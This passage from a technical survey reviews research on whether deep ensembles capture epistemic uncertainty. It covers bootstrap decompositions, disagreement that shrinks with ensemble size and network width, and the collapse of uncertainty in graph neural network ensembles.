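They see no contradiction with Wild and colleagues, because Wild and colleagues fix the prior in advance. This is right and matches the infinite-width result, where some prior reproduces the trained ensemble for any single data set, but in general no fixed prior does so for every data set. Their description of Wild and colleagues as requiring joint training and an explicit diversity term is less accurate. The Langevin ensemble trains its members independently and still reaches the posterior, because of the noise and the pull towards the prior.

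### Training randomness and data sampling

The bootstrap is a classical way to estimate uncertainty without a prior. It imitates collecting a new data set by giving random weights to the training examples, refits the model to each reweighted set and measures how much the results vary. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) uses the bootstrap to connect ensembles with Bayesian uncertainty.

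Their target is the mutual information of a Bayesian model, computed over the posterior on its parameters instead of over ensemble members. They prove an approximation for large data sets. With two classes, the mutual information is about v/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of its predicted probability. That comes to 2v when p is 0.5 and 5.6v when p is 0.9, so the same variance indicates more ignorance when the outcome is nearly certain. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. They also prove that the bootstrap version of the mutual information becomes correct as the data set grows.

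When we retrain a neural network on reweighted data, its initial weights and the order of its examples change too. The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into a part due to data sampling and a part due to this training randomness. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so its mutual information should match the second part.

To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on the full data and another 25 on each of 25 reweighted data sets, a total of 650 networks. They repeated the test on ImageNet photographs with ensembles of ten, and also on news articles and photographs of skin lesions. The columns below give the slopes of lines fitted across test examples and a rank correlation. A slope of 1 would mean equal size on average.

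| Data | Ensemble, relative to training randomness | Data sampling, relative to training randomness | Rank correlation of ensemble and training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| News articles | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Ensembles captured about 90% of the uncertainty due to training, and ranked the examples almost identically. Training randomness also contributed more uncertainty than data sampling in every case. We can roughly estimate from the slopes that an ensemble captures 0.98/1.11 = 88% of the total uncertainty on CIFAR-10, but only 0.84/1.66 = 51% on the skin lesions. The skin lesion data set has only 900 training images, so ensembles missed the most where data were scarcest.

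Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they approximate most of an estimate that is correct for large data sets. But the proof applies only when the model's parameters are identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different predictions, and the model can represent the true distribution. Training then has one best answer, so different random starts give the same result and the training part is zero. In the networks they tested, the training part is the largest. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether that part measures ignorance, and Jain and Bates call its assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

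The experiment may also understate the data-sampling part, because its bootstrap gives every example a positive weight. A wide network trained to convergence with squared error fits every label exactly, whatever the positive weights are. In that limit, reweighting doesn't change the function the network learns, so the data-sampling part is exactly zero. Networks that nearly memorise CIFAR-10 may be close to this limit. But if the label in the running example has a noise variance of 0.25, drawing a new label would add 0.471² × 0.25 = 0.055 to the variance of the prediction at the test input.

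They advise that a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than further data would. This makes sense for the randomness of a single network's prediction, which averaging removes. It also shows that more computation can reduce much of an ensemble's reported epistemic uncertainty without any new knowledge of the world.

### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

Averaging also hides disagreement. If we group networks into ensembles and average within each, the averages differ less than the individual networks do. In the running example, with infinitely wide networks, the variance between the averages of M-member ensembles is 0.648/M, or 0.081 for M = 8. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* shows that the mutual information between the ensembles and the label likewise goes to zero as the ensembles grow. Regrouping the networks doesn't change their total disagreement, only how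 much of it is between ensembles and how much is within them.

The paper demonstrates this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treated as 24 separate members, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers steadily shrank, and it slowly became less effective at distinguishing these photographs from images like the training data.

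The paper mainly proposes that a wide network may be an implicit ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. This would explain why ensembles of wider networks disagree less. In tests on handwritten digits with ensembles of ten, mutual information fell as the networks widened, while accuracy stayed about the same and detection of clothing images improved slightly. Disagreement can therefore shrink while becoming more useful for ranking inputs, although the paper cites another study in which detection got much worse with width on CIFAR-10.

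The paper looks for the hidden ensemble by extracting one from a single wide network. It learns ten sets of on–off masks that select different rows and columns of the weight matrices, rewarding masks that fit the training data and differ from one another. The ten subnetworks recovered most of the mutual information of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. But the original wide network's entropy detected unfamiliar images better than the extracted ensemble's entropy did. The result is only weak evidence that a network naturally contains an ensemble, because the reward for different masks helps create the disagreement.

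The paper also links the collapse to the neural tangent kernel, claiming that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from any initialisation. This is true if every member starts from the zero function or if the scaling lets the networks learn features, but not in the standard fixed-kernel limit, where the members' variance at the running example's test input stays at 0.648.

### Graph neural networks

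Collapse can also come from the architecture. A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the junctions of a road network, or about whole graphs, such as molecules. In the usual design, each layer updates every node by combining its information with its neighbours'. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets.

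The worst result was on traffic speeds in a road network. The trivial method in this table predicts the same normal distribution everywhere, and lower numbers are better:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

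The ensemble predicted speeds better than the trivial method, but its likelihood was much worse because its error bars were too narrow. Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes highest at the junctions with training data. The Gaussian process correctly became less certain away from the data. The problem suits a Gaussian process because speeds vary smoothly along roads and the junctions have no other informative features.

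Six other data sets gave less extreme results. In vision studies, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the test labels than a single network does. On these six, the gain was under 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a best case of 14%. In classification, the members' disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. Ensembles of ten did no better, and the gain stayed below 3% on deliberately shifted data.

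Vieira and colleagues then checked where the small gains came from. In regression, they paired the ensemble's average prediction with the noise variance of one randomly chosen member, which discards the members' disagreement. On two of the three data sets this did almost as well as the full ensemble, so the benefit came from more accurate averages. The members had not converged to the same weights, since a network with their averaged weights generally did worse than a single member, but they computed nearly the same function.

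To explain this, the paper proves a bound for predictions on nodes. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes, which is small when predictions vary smoothly. If every member fits the training labels exactly and their average energy is at most ρ, then

total variance over all nodes ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

where E is the least energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and λ is a number that is small when some nodes have poor connections to the training nodes. Members can disagree only as far as their spare energy allows.

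In a graph of three nodes in a row, with training labels 0 and 2 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, which gives energy 1 + 1 = 2. A member that predicts 1 + d has energy 2 + 2d², and λ is 2 for this graph. If the members' average energy is 2.5, the variance at the middle node is at most 0.25.

Combining information from neighbours tends to make predictions smooth, which keeps ρ small. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because ρ depends on the trained weights. This tendency is consistent with the largest regression gain occurring on a graph where neighbouring nodes tend to differ, since a good model needs more energy there.

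Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because the Bayesian graph network in the road experiment belongs to the same family of architectures and had a much better likelihood than the ensemble. The Bayesian network samples weights around one solution, while the ensemble trains to several solutions that compute almost the same function. Vieira and colleagues suggest using validation data to choose the best of several trained networks, since this could keep most of the ensemble's gain while running only one network.
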